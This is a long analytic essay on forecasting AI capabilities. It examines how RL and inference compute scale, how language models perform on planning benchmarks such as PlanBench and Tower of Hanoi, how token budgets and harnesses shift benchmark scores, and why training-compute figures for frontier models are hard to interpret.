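Shen and colleagues' chess experiments are the most direct evidence that pre-training can be used to forecast what RL will achieve, but that evidence depends on holding the type of data fixed. Their models were all trained on the same kind of chess games, so a lower loss nearly always meant that a model had learned more of what the puzzles required. In the word-problem experiments by Zhang, Neubig and Yue, models with the same training compute gained very different amounts from RL because their pre-training text differed.

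A smaller check outside chess used a 1-billion-parameter language model, saved at several points between 10 and 200 billion tokens of pre-training on mathematical text. The later versions again scored higher after the same amount of RL and improved faster. The check used only one model size, so it can't show whether a larger model with the same loss would gain as much.

The chess results also show that, for solving puzzles on the first try, the best split of compute between pre-training and RL depended on the budget. With little compute, it was best to use nearly all of it on pre-training, because RL did not make up for a weak starting model. As the budget grew, the best share for RL rose, from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model. For puzzles solved at least once in 16 tries, RL helped the larger models little, and more pre-training was often the better use of compute.

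### Reading OpenAI's charts

The companies that train the largest models publish much less. When OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it showed two charts of AIME scores, one against RL compute and one against inference compute. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, compared their slopes in October 2025. Over a roughly hundredfold increase in each kind of compute, the score rose from about 33% to 66% with RL and from about 20% to 80% with inference.

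The gains are easier to compare as odds. Going from 33% to 66% multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 4 (from 1:2 to 2:1), while going from 20% to 80% multiplies them by 16 (from 1:4 to 4:1). If a hundredfold increase in RL compute multiplies the odds by 4, then multiplying them by 16 takes two such increases, or 10,000 times the compute. So on Ord's reading, RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude of compute as inference does for the same gain. A later chart for OpenAI's o3 is roughly consistent with this, showing a rise from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

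The evidence comes from two or three charts from one company, each with few points and all for the same maths contest. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 charts, so Ord had to infer the hundredfold range from the spacing. The effects of RL and inference compute are also hard to separate, because RL teaches a model to make good use of longer answers. Ord found further support in the number of tokens that o3 and GPT-5 need to match each other, but this assumes that GPT-5 had ten times as much RL compute as o3, which OpenAI has not confirmed. The charts are reasonable evidence that RL had a shallower slope on this test, but they are too limited to establish a ratio of exactly two.

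The slope also looks very different from that in the academic experiments. With the standard recipe of Khatri and colleagues, a model needs about 4 times the compute to go from 20% to 80% of its total gain, while Ord's reading of OpenAI's charts implies that raising a score from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times the compute. The two aren't strictly comparable, since one is a share of a model's own gain and the other is a test score. Still, the gap suggests that OpenAI did more than run one fixed recipe for longer. A fixed recipe levels off, but a company can keep improving its models by adding harder problems, changing the method or starting from a better base model. If so, OpenAI's charts reflect several changes at once, much like a curve drawn through models from different developers.

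Ord estimates that RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to give a gain as large as the step from one main GPT generation to the next. He starts from earlier estimates that a thousandfold increase in inference compute is worth a hundredfold increase in training compute, then doubles the orders of magnitude from three to six. The result is very sensitive to this multiplier. If it is 1.8 instead of 2, the required increase drops to about 250,000-fold.

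### The limit set by the training budget

A shallow slope matters less while RL uses little compute. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, ten times as much RL raises the total by only 9%. If it already uses as much as pre-training, ten times as much RL multiplies the total by 5.5. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* used this to argue that the rapid growth in RL compute could not last, because once RL makes up most of a training run, it can't grow faster than the run. OpenAI had increased RL compute tenfold between o1 and o3, which came out four months apart, while the total compute of training runs was growing about fourfold a year.

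The date when RL compute would catch up with total training compute depends on how far behind it started, and public estimates of that differ. Epoch AI put the RL compute for DeepSeek-R1 at about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 20% of its base model's pre-training compute. Khatri and colleagues give 100,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero, or 3.75% of pre-training compute. That would be about 10^23 FLOP at the 30% efficiency that Epoch AI assumes for a similar chip. The largest training runs at the time used more than 10^26 FLOP. If RL compute grew tenfold every four months and total compute grew fourfold a year, RL would catch up in about 11 months from the higher estimate and 15 months from the lower one. The sixfold difference between the estimates therefore moves the date by only about four months.

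Epoch AI listed several ways the forecast could fail. Developers might run out of suitable problems, or need to spend much of their compute on experiments to find out which problems and rewards work. Progress could also continue after compute growth slows, if it came mostly from better data and algorithms. And some models had reached high scores with very little RL. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning first learned from solutions written by an OpenAI model, then used less than 10^20 FLOP for RL, under 0.01% of its pre-training compute.

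At least one company seems to have reached the limit quickly. A chart xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 put RL compute about equal to pre-training compute. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close behind, and that another tenfold increase would be the last cheap one. Developers rarely publish the figures, so it is hard to check whether growth in RL compute has since slowed to the pace of total training compute. Better models would not refute the argument, because it is about a limit on compute growth and models can also improve in other ways. According to Cheng and colleagues, Meta reported in April 2026 that the training scores of its Muse Spark model rose in a straight line with the logarithm of RL steps. The scores showed no ceiling within the range Meta plotted, but training scores can keep rising after scores on other tests have stopped.

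Outsiders applying a published RL curve to a frontier model also have to extrapolate far beyond the compute used to fit it. The longest run by Khatri and colleagues took 100,000 chip-hours, enough for at most about 9 × 10^23 operations. That is less than a hundredth of what the largest training runs used in 2025. The paper's own forecasts extrapolated to two or three times the compute, with the model, problems and method held fixed.

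## Does planning ability grow predictably with scale?

Most of the curves fitted so far are for mathematics, where a program can compare the model's final number with the right one. A program can check a plan just as strictly. Researchers in automated planning have held competitions for their own software since 1998, so when language models arrived, these researchers already had hard problems and strong planning software to test them against. But they have rarely known the training compute of the models they tested.

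### A plan that a program can check

Suppose block C sits on block A, and block B is alone on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A robot hand can pick up a block from the table, put one down, stack the block it holds on another, or unstack a block from another. The state is a list of facts, such as which block rests on which, which blocks are clear (have nothing on top) and whether the hand is empty. Each action has conditions and effects. For example, the hand can pick up B only if B is clear and on the table and the hand is empty, and afterwards the hand holds B.

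One valid plan is to unstack C from A, put C down, pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A and stack A on B. A planner that takes the two parts of the goal in the order given can put A on B as soon as C is out of the way, but then it has to take A off again to move B.

*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) uses a program to check each plan by replaying it from the start. The program checks that each action is correctly formed, that the action's conditions hold in the current state, and that the goal holds at the end. A plan must pass all three checks. Random moves seldom do, because three blocks can form 13 arrangements, five can form 501 and ten can form almost 59 million.

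A planner can find a valid Blocksworld plan by unstacking everything onto the table and then building each tower from the bottom up, which takes at most four actions per block. Writing a long valid plan therefore requires careful tracking of the blocks more than clever search. Finding the shortest plan is much harder.

### Blocks in disguise

*PlanBench* (2022), from computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, tested language models on problems like this, written in plain English. Its 600 Blocksworld problems have three to five blocks and take 2 to 16 actions. The benchmark also includes disguised versions of the problems. In one, "pick up" becomes "attack", "unstack" becomes "feast" and a clear block is a "province", while another uses random strings. For a conventional planning program, the disguised problems are identical to the originals.

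If a model's score falls when the names change, the model was relying not only on the rules in the prompt but also on what the words usually mean, or on Blocksworld solutions in its training text. But a lower score doesn't prove that the model can't plan, because misleading words also make the problem harder to follow. They would probably slow people down too.

*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reported that GPT-4 solved 210 of the 600 ordinary problems, one of the problems disguised with misleading names and none of those disguised with random names. By September 2024, the best model without reasoning training, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the ordinary problems, according to *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024). Scores on the disguised problems were still very low. The 2024 paper took this as support for the view that language models mostly retrieve something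 close to what they have read, and that retrieval alone can't solve planning problems in general.

*Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) describes a clear case of such retrieval. A model trained on planning problems scored 0% on disguised Blocksworld and tended to ignore the new rules and answer with the original actions. Other failures had less to do with planning. *Thinking Forward and Backward* (2024) found that models given PlanBench's original prompt often got the starting arrangement wrong, and had them briefly summarize it before planning.

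In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), Kambhampati's group reported that o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1, solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% of those with misleading names and 37.3% of those with random names. Its accuracy still depended heavily on the names, but earlier models had solved only a few per cent of the problems with misleading names and none of those with random names.

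### Frontier models against classical planners

o1-preview scored close to the maximum on PlanBench problems with ordinary names. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) used a much harder test. It had 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight domains (a domain is a set of rules, such as Blocksworld's), with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld. Each model had one attempt per problem and no software tools. The paper compared the models with three classical planners, which had one processor core and 30 minutes per problem. The table comes from the paper's revised version, which includes Google's 2026 model Gemini 3.1 Pro.

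| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (standard planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best planner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over the best planner, Scorpion Maidu, depends on the choice of domains. Gemini solved 89 of 90 problems in two domains with repetitive plans, while Scorpion Maidu solved 53. One domain is about serving sandwiches to children with allergies, and the other is about collecting spanners to tighten nuts. In the other six domains, Scorpion Maidu solved 181 problems and Gemini solved 156. Small differences are weak evidence with only one attempt per problem. In one delivery domain, for example, Gemini solved four more problems with random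 names than with ordinary ones. The planners also ran on a tiny fraction of the hardware Gemini used.

Even so, the result rules out the claim that language models can't plan at all. Some of the valid plans were several hundred actions long. Memorization doesn't explain these plans well. Gemini's chain of thought showed that it recognized four of the domains, including Blocksworld, from their structure despite the random names. But in the four domains it never recognized, it solved 141 problems with ordinary names and 134 with random ones.

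Success on one kind of planning problem may not carry over to another. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) notes that recent studies of models trained on planning problems found limited transfer to new domains. The paper uses a plan checker's verdict as the RL reward, so the model learns from whether a plan works rather than from how closely it matches an example.

The token limit also affects a model's score. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* capped each answer at 2,048 tokens, while Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used all of its 65,536 reasoning tokens on a disguised problem. A forecast of planning ability therefore has to state the token limit as well as the domain.

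### Scale or reasoning training?

Before models were trained to reason, newer and larger ones improved mainly on the ordinary problems. GPT-3.5 solved none of the Blocksworld problems written in plain English, GPT-4 solved 35%, and Llama 3.1 405B solved almost 63%. Training Llama took more than 100 times as much compute as training GPT-3, yet scores on the disguised problems barely rose until o1-preview.

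OpenAI's models show the same jump on the harder test. GPT-4.1 solved 20 ordinary problems and no disguised ones, while GPT-5 solved 205 ordinary problems and 152 disguised ones. Corrêa and colleagues think training for reasoning probably explains the jump. OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of either model, so GPT-5 may also have had more pre-training.

DeepSeek's models allow a cleaner comparison, because R1 is DeepSeek-V3 with further training. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) compared the two on four puzzles, and also compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off. They gave both models in each pair the same number of tokens, which the non-thinking model could use for repeated attempts. The thinking models did clearly better on puzzles of medium difficulty. They did no better on easy puzzles, and sometimes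 worse, and both kinds of model failed completely on hard ones.

The two DeepSeek models had the same pre-training compute, so it can't explain the gap between them. R1 also solved 93 disguised problems in the test by Corrêa and colleagues, although its pre-training used less than a tenth as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B's. A forecaster extrapolating from the scores of ordinary language models in mid-2024 would have predicted steady gains on the undisguised problems and almost none on the disguised ones, and the second prediction would have been wrong within months.

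The cause of the gains since then is less clear. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro are both reasoning models, but Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 161 ordinary problems and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. Google has not published the compute for either, so more pre-training, more RL and better data are all possible explanations.

### Do larger networks learn to search?

Experiments on small networks can vary size while holding everything else fixed. The simplest form of planning is finding a route through a graph, a set of points joined by links. In Blocksworld, each point is an arrangement of blocks and each link is an action. Saparov, Kim and He (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained small transformers on this task alone. Each network received a list of one-way links, a start and a goal, and had to name the next point on a path to the goal. The researchers generated new graphs throughout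 training so that the data never ran out, and designed them so that no shortcut would reveal the answer.

A network with six layers learned to search graphs of up to 41 points almost perfectly. For each point, it stored the set of other points within reach, and each layer merged overlapping sets, so the distance covered could double with every layer. This is a real search method, but after training on routes that needed up to 12 steps of lookahead, the network could handle no more than 14.

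As the graphs got larger, a network of fixed size became less likely to learn the task, and adding parameters did not help. On graphs with 31 points, wider networks reached an early plateau in the loss sooner, but the amount of training needed to get past it had no visible relation to network size.

Writing out the steps did not remove the problem either. In one version, the network learned depth-first search, which follows a path to a dead end and then backs up to try another. Larger networks needed fewer examples to learn it, but each example took more compute to process, so they needed many more FLOP in total than small ones. In this experiment, the additional training compute did not produce any extra ability.

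Saparov and colleagues conclude that standard training on larger transformers will not produce robust search, though they allow that much larger models might differ. I think this conclusion is too strong, because their networks were tiny and had learned nothing else, whereas a large language model starts with many skills that it could combine into a search. The experiment does show that a network can fail to learn an ability even with enough capacity and unlimited data.

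### A shortcut in next-token training

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) gives a reason why this can happen. In its task, the model has to write out the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a goal at the end of one of the star's arms. Only choosing the first point after the centre requires planning, because every point from there on has just one link leading outwards.

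During next-token training, the model predicts each point on the path after seeing the correct points before it. It can therefore predict every point after the first choice by looking up a single link, without knowing where the goal is. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's cues. Once the model has learned this shortcut, it can learn to work out the route to the goal only from predicting the first choice.

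The loss gives little sign of the failure. Suppose the star has five arms, the path has five points including the centre, and there are 100 possible labels. A model that guesses labels at random has a loss of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats per point. A model that uses the shortcut has no loss on four of the points and a loss of ln 5, or about 1.6 nats, on the point where it must choose an arm, so its average loss is 0.32 nats per point. That is 93% lower than random guessing, but the model still picks the right arm only one time in five.

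In the experiments, transformers trained from scratch, a pre-trained GPT-2 and Mamba (a different type of network) all did about as well on new graphs as a random choice of arm, even after training on 200,000 graphs of the same shape. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) reports the same pattern in a later experiment, where the networks began to memorize the first choice on the training graphs but stayed at chance on new ones.

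More data doesn't remove the shortcut, because the shortcut works on every example, and a larger network can use it too. The real method is also hard to find from the first choice alone. If the method has five stages and the network could use any of ten operations at each, there are 100,000 combinations, and a nearly correct one may do no better than a guess. A larger network can try more combinations at once, but this argument gives no reason to expect ability to rise smoothly with size.

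Small changes to the training made the task easy. When Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models to write the path backwards from the goal, even models trained from scratch learned it, because each point has only one link leading back towards the centre. Hiding the earlier parts of the answer during training also worked on some of the easier graphs, but on most graphs the models trained this way failed to learn even the training examples.

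This may help explain why reasoning training mattered so much for planning. A model that writes a chain of thought can work backwards from the goal before choosing its first move. If RL rewards only a complete valid plan, the model gets no reward for looking up the later steps when the first one is wrong. But the star experiments didn't test this explanation.

### Planning a few words ahead

Some planning happens inside the network, with no written steps. In 2025 Anthropic researchers studied how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model completes rhyming couplets. As Hanna and Ameisen (2026) recount in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, the model followed a line ending in "grab it" with one ending in "rabbit". The Anthropic researchers found a feature (a pattern of activity that stands for one concept) for the planned rhyme. By intervening on such features, they could change both the final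 word and the words leading up to it.

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether this kind of planning grows with size, using five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In the simplest task, a model continues a sentence such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The right continuation is "an accountant", and the model can choose "an" reliably only if it has already chosen the noun. All five models usually wrote "a" when it was correct. When "an" was correct, the two smallest models still always wrote "a", accuracy rose smoothly across the middle two, and only the largest was right more than 80% of the time.

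When the team then switched off the features for the planned noun, the models became less likely to write "an". Making those features five times as strong corrected many of the errors, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which often failed without help. So part of the mechanism was in place before the behaviour became reliable, and a developer could have measured it as an early sign of the ability.

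The results for couplets were different. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time. When researchers steered the larger models towards a different rhyme, the models switched to it in up to about 40% of cases, so they already represented a rhyme before reaching it. But they did not adapt the rest of the line to the new rhyme. A model was just as likely to end with the new rhyme when given the original line as when given the line produced under steering. Larger models planned short phrases, such as "in the night", more often, but still rarely.

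Hanna and Ameisen suspect that models learn to plan only after they have used up simpler ways to reduce the loss. Next-token training also somewhat reduces the pressure to plan, because it supplies the correct "an" even if the model would have written "a". They expect RL to create more pressure, because the model has to continue from its own choices. On their account, a model learns each kind of planning separately, depending on how common and how useful it is. If so, the trend for "a" and "an" would be of little use in predicting when couplet planning will appear. The study covers one model family and measures parameters, not compute, so it supports the view that planning improves with scale but can't be used to forecast planning ability from training compute.

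### Making a plan and carrying it out

A model can fail at a long task because it chose the wrong steps or because it made a mistake in carrying one out. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, removed the first cause by putting the plan and all the necessary knowledge in the prompt, so that the task tested only execution. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

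Nearly all the models got the first step right, so larger models had no advantage there. But they lasted much longer than small ones, because small differences in reliability compound over many turns. Even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested, which had 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns when it had to answer without thinking.

The error rate also rose as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues changed how many of the earlier answers in the conversation were wrong. Models made more errors when more of their earlier answers were wrong. Scale did not fix this. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after 100 turns when the earlier answers were all correct, but they still made more errors when some were wrong. Turning on thinking did fix it in the Qwen3 models, whose accuracy stayed stable even when every earlier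 answer was wrong.

The team also tested how many steps a model could carry out in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 could not manage four when it answered immediately, while R1, built on the same pre-training, could do more than 100. GPT-5 reached 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432, which correspond to about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps and one in 2,000, respectively. The task involves only addition, though, whereas the longest plans in real work also involve choices.

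This distinction matters for the best-known claim that reasoning models can't plan. Shojaee and colleagues tested models on four puzzles of increasing size, including the Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one, which takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. Accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size in each puzzle. Near that size, the models also began to use fewer reasoning tokens, although they had not reached their token limit. The team concluded that the models had failed to develop general problem-solving abilities for planning.

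Lawsen (2025) raised several objections in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment he credits mostly to Anthropic's Claude Opus. The most serious is that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so the Apple team had marked models wrong for failing to solve impossible puzzles. He also argued that long Hanoi solutions don't fit within the output limit of 64,000 tokens. At 10 tokens per move, 13 disks would take about 82,000. When he asked instead for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, several models did well.

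The River Crossing objection is correct, but the others are weaker. Models had begun to fail by the 8-disk Tower of Hanoi, whose solution has 255 moves and takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges that the models failed well before the token limit and suggests that they cut their answers short. His program test had few trials, as he admits, and the Hanoi program is a standard textbook exercise that a model could have memorized.

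*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model still began to fail at around 8 disks in Tower of Hanoi when it was asked for only a few moves at a time, which removes the output limit. On solvable versions of River Crossing, it succeeded with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four. The hardest versions had only four or five pairs and a boat for three, because few sequences of moves solve them. So the length of a solution is a poor guide to how much planning the puzzle needs.

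Much of the Tower of Hanoi failure looks like poor execution. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time will solve 73% of puzzles with 5 disks, 28% with 7, 8% with 8 and under 1% with 9. The apparent collapse occurs because each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple also gave models the solution method in the prompt, and the models failed at about the same point. The team saw this as a further limit on reasoning, but it is what one would expect if the models already knew the method and kept making mistakes in carrying it out.

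A constant error rate doesn't explain everything, however. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past 100 moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12. It also failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in only 11 moves. The Apple team suspects that the model had seen few such puzzles in training.

### No tested compute law

None of these studies fitted a law relating training compute to planning ability and tested it on a larger model. Sinha and colleagues had at most four model sizes from any family and declined to fit such a law, even for execution. Corrêa and colleagues compared several generations of models, but most of the developers have not published their training compute. Cheng and colleagues came closest by extending an RL curve on one planning benchmark, but the curve started from a finished base model and was extended only to about twice the compute.

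A researcher could test such a law on a family of open models with known training compute. They would give every model the same RL, measure the largest disguised problem that each smaller model can solve half the time, and use those results to predict the largest model's result before testing it. They would have to do this separately for each domain and at a stated token limit, because the domain and the limit both change the score so much.

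As with arithmetic, the choice of measure would affect the shape of the curve. Suppose that a larger model makes one error per 1,000 moves in the Tower of Hanoi, instead of one per 100. The longest sequence of moves it completes without error half the time grows tenfold. The tallest tower it solves at least half the time goes from 6 disks to 9, and its success rate on 8 disks rises from 8% to 77%.

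## Is training compute still the right measure when models compute longer before answering?

Training compute is fixed once a model is finished, but whoever runs the model still decides how much compute to spend on each answer. A forecast based on training compute therefore has to predict how each model's score changes with the compute spent per answer, rather than a single score.

### One model, many scores

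The best-known early curve comes from OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, the 2024 announcement of o1. *Scaling inference* points out that each tenfold increase in inference compute raised the model's accuracy on AIME problems by about the same number of percentage points. But the chart covered one maths contest and, on Ord's reading, only about a hundredfold range of compute.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since published curves with much larger token budgets in *More compute, more capability* (2026). It tested AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with software, and gradually raised the number of tokens they could use. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. On the institute's own cybersecurity tasks, the success rate rose steadily with the budget. About 8% of these tasks took the agents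 at least 10 million tokens to solve, and some took up to 50 million.

AISI also found that the tokens an agent needs grow with the time the task would take a skilled human. The relation is a power law with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1.0, so a ten-hour task takes 5 to 10 times as many tokens as a one-hour task. (The post's own rough examples, thousands of tokens for a minute of work and billions for a week, imply a steeper law. A 40-hour week is 2,400 minutes, which at an exponent of 1 would turn thousands of tokens into millions.)

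A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert about 20 hours with a budget below 30 million tokens. For the best current models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the 80% time horizon on cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found a similar effect at a 50% success rate. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when its budget was raised from 2 million to 10 million tokens.

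The token budget affects how fast measured horizons grow, as well as how long they are. Newer models gained more from extra tokens, so for models released over the past year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated that horizons double every 4.7 months at the smaller budget. If that rate held for the same models, the steeper trend would mean a doubling about every 3 months. Two forecasters could therefore test the same models and disagree this much only because they chose different token budgets.

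Scores can rise with the token budget because thinking longer helps on a given task, or simply because larger tasks need more tokens, as they would need more hours from a person. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates these two effects. Benchmarks mix long and short tasks, so part of the rise in AISI's curves comes from agents having enough tokens to finish the long ones.

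### Where the curves flatten

On HealthBench, a healthcare test, every model AISI tested levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and little where feedback is weak. Scores on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, which ranks models on puzzle games, also typically flatten as reasoning time increases. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that performance stopped rising past a certain number of tokens in every release period it studied.

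Some of these limits may come from the test. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the technical paper behind AISI's curves, warns that a cap on turns or a timeout can produce a plateau. If an agent may take only 50 actions, a larger token budget stops helping once it has taken them. A forecaster who sees a flat curve should find out what stopped the runs before treating the curve's highest point as the model's limit.

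### Beyond the compute used in training

Even without caps, a model may stop improving because it never learned to use so much compute. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) considers a model trained with RL on chains of thought of up to 100,000 tokens. Such a model might improve with more tokens only up to about 100,000, or it might keep improving at a million or more, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation. He thinks there is good evidence that o1 and DeepSeek-R1 stopped improving near the lengths they were trained on, and that developers began to master compute extrapolation only within the past year, perhaps only in some fields.

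One unusually long training task shouldn't move the boundary between the two, because the model can't have learned much from it. Tillman therefore defines the boundary, N, so that 99% of the training compute goes to tasks that each use no more than N FLOP. He then describes a model's extrapolation by its ceiling, the multiple of N at which improvement ends, and its slope. If f is a curve fitted to scores below N, the score at a larger amount of compute x is

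f(N) + p × (f(x) − f(N))

where p is the slope. At p = 1 the old trend continues, and at p = 0 the score stays where it was at N. Take three invented models that gain 10 points for every tenfold increase in tokens up to 100,000, which is N for all of them.

| Tokens per task | p = 0 | p = 0.5 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 million | 50% | 55% | 60% |
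| 100 million | 50% | 65% | 80% |

All three score the same on a test that stops at 100,000 tokens, although the third can reach 80% with a larger budget. This underestimate matters most in tests for dangerous abilities, where the tester wants to know the most a model can do and an attacker may be willing to pay for a thousand times as many tokens. A test with a modest budget was a better guide to models of the first kind, as long as the budget reached N.

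But outsiders don't know N, so they can't tell from a model's curve which kind it is. AISI's steeper curves for newer models fit Tillman's account, but developers may simply have trained those models on longer tasks, which would raise N. Tillman expects the slope to fall at budgets far above N. He also expects high ceilings mainly in fields such as maths and cybersecurity, where a model can recognize partial progress. AISI's explanation for the plateau on HealthBench is similar.

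### The software around the model

The score also depends on the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the task. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. A model has to explore each game, infer the goal and plan its moves, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The standard one, used for every developer's models, lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The other uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The table shows four of the six reasoning levels, with the cost of each run.

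| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

All eight scores come from one model, so training compute explains none of the differences between them. The gap between the two harnesses' best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, doesn't measure the effect of inference compute either, because the harnesses differ in what information the model retains and the two runs used different effort levels. By most signs, the higher-scoring run also used less compute. On the combinations of game and effort level that both harnesses solved, runs with OpenAI's context management used 49% fewer tokens. Even within the standard harness, the best score came from the cheapest run. To isolate the effect of compute,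 a tester would have to keep the harness fixed and change only the token budget.

OpenAI had described the problem in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness then discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long, so the model had to work out the game again at each move. Changing both settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output tokens to a sixth. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but it also runs the model with these settings in its products.

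Mixing scores from different harnesses makes progress look faster than it was. A widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a large gain.

Token counts can also leave out part of the computation. In a third set-up, ARC Prize let Astra run its own code, and Astra wrote search algorithms and planners for individual games. Running these programs uses processor time but no tokens.

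### A better reasoner from less training compute

Training compute had become harder to interpret even before these tests. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier, although GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks. OpenAI has not published the training compute for either model.

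Epoch AI attributes this to the better return from reasoning training. Developers had typically spent about 100 times as much on pre-training as on post-training. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new methods let a developer get the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of reasoning training performs at least as well as one with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of ordinary post-training, at about a ninth of the cost. A developer could then spend part of the saving on more RL and get a better model that still took less compute overall.

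A smaller model also needs less compute to write each token. At 20 training tokens per parameter, a model with a tenth of the pre-training compute has about a third of the parameters, so it can write roughly three times as many tokens for the same inference compute.

Pre-training may still have been working. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a blog post by tmychow, fitted a trend to eight Llama 3 models and found that GPT-4.5 scored about as well as its compute predicted, or better. Chips were also scarce. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that a GPT-5 that followed the old pattern of using about 100 times the compute of the previous generation would have needed 10^27 FLOP. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that this would occupy at least 200,000 chips, when OpenAI had about 500,000 for all its work.

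The comparison between GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 covers only the final training run of each. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. It also asks whether a small model's total should include the compute of a larger model that wrote some of its training data. GPT-5 could have taken less compute than GPT-4.5 or more, depending on what the total includes.

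### Forecasting without the figures

There appears to be no reliable public figure for the training compute of GPT-6 Astra, its successor GPT-6.2 Astra or the other closed frontier models of 2026. In *Frontier training compute*, Poleg charts estimates from Epoch AI's database for the largest known runs up to August 2026, but warns that the values for recent and undisclosed models are uncertain.

Some older estimates in that database are also unsuitable for testing a forecast. Epoch AI lists Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, a value it inferred from benchmark scores. If a researcher plots the model's scores against this estimate, the model will fall near the curve whether or not compute predicts scores.

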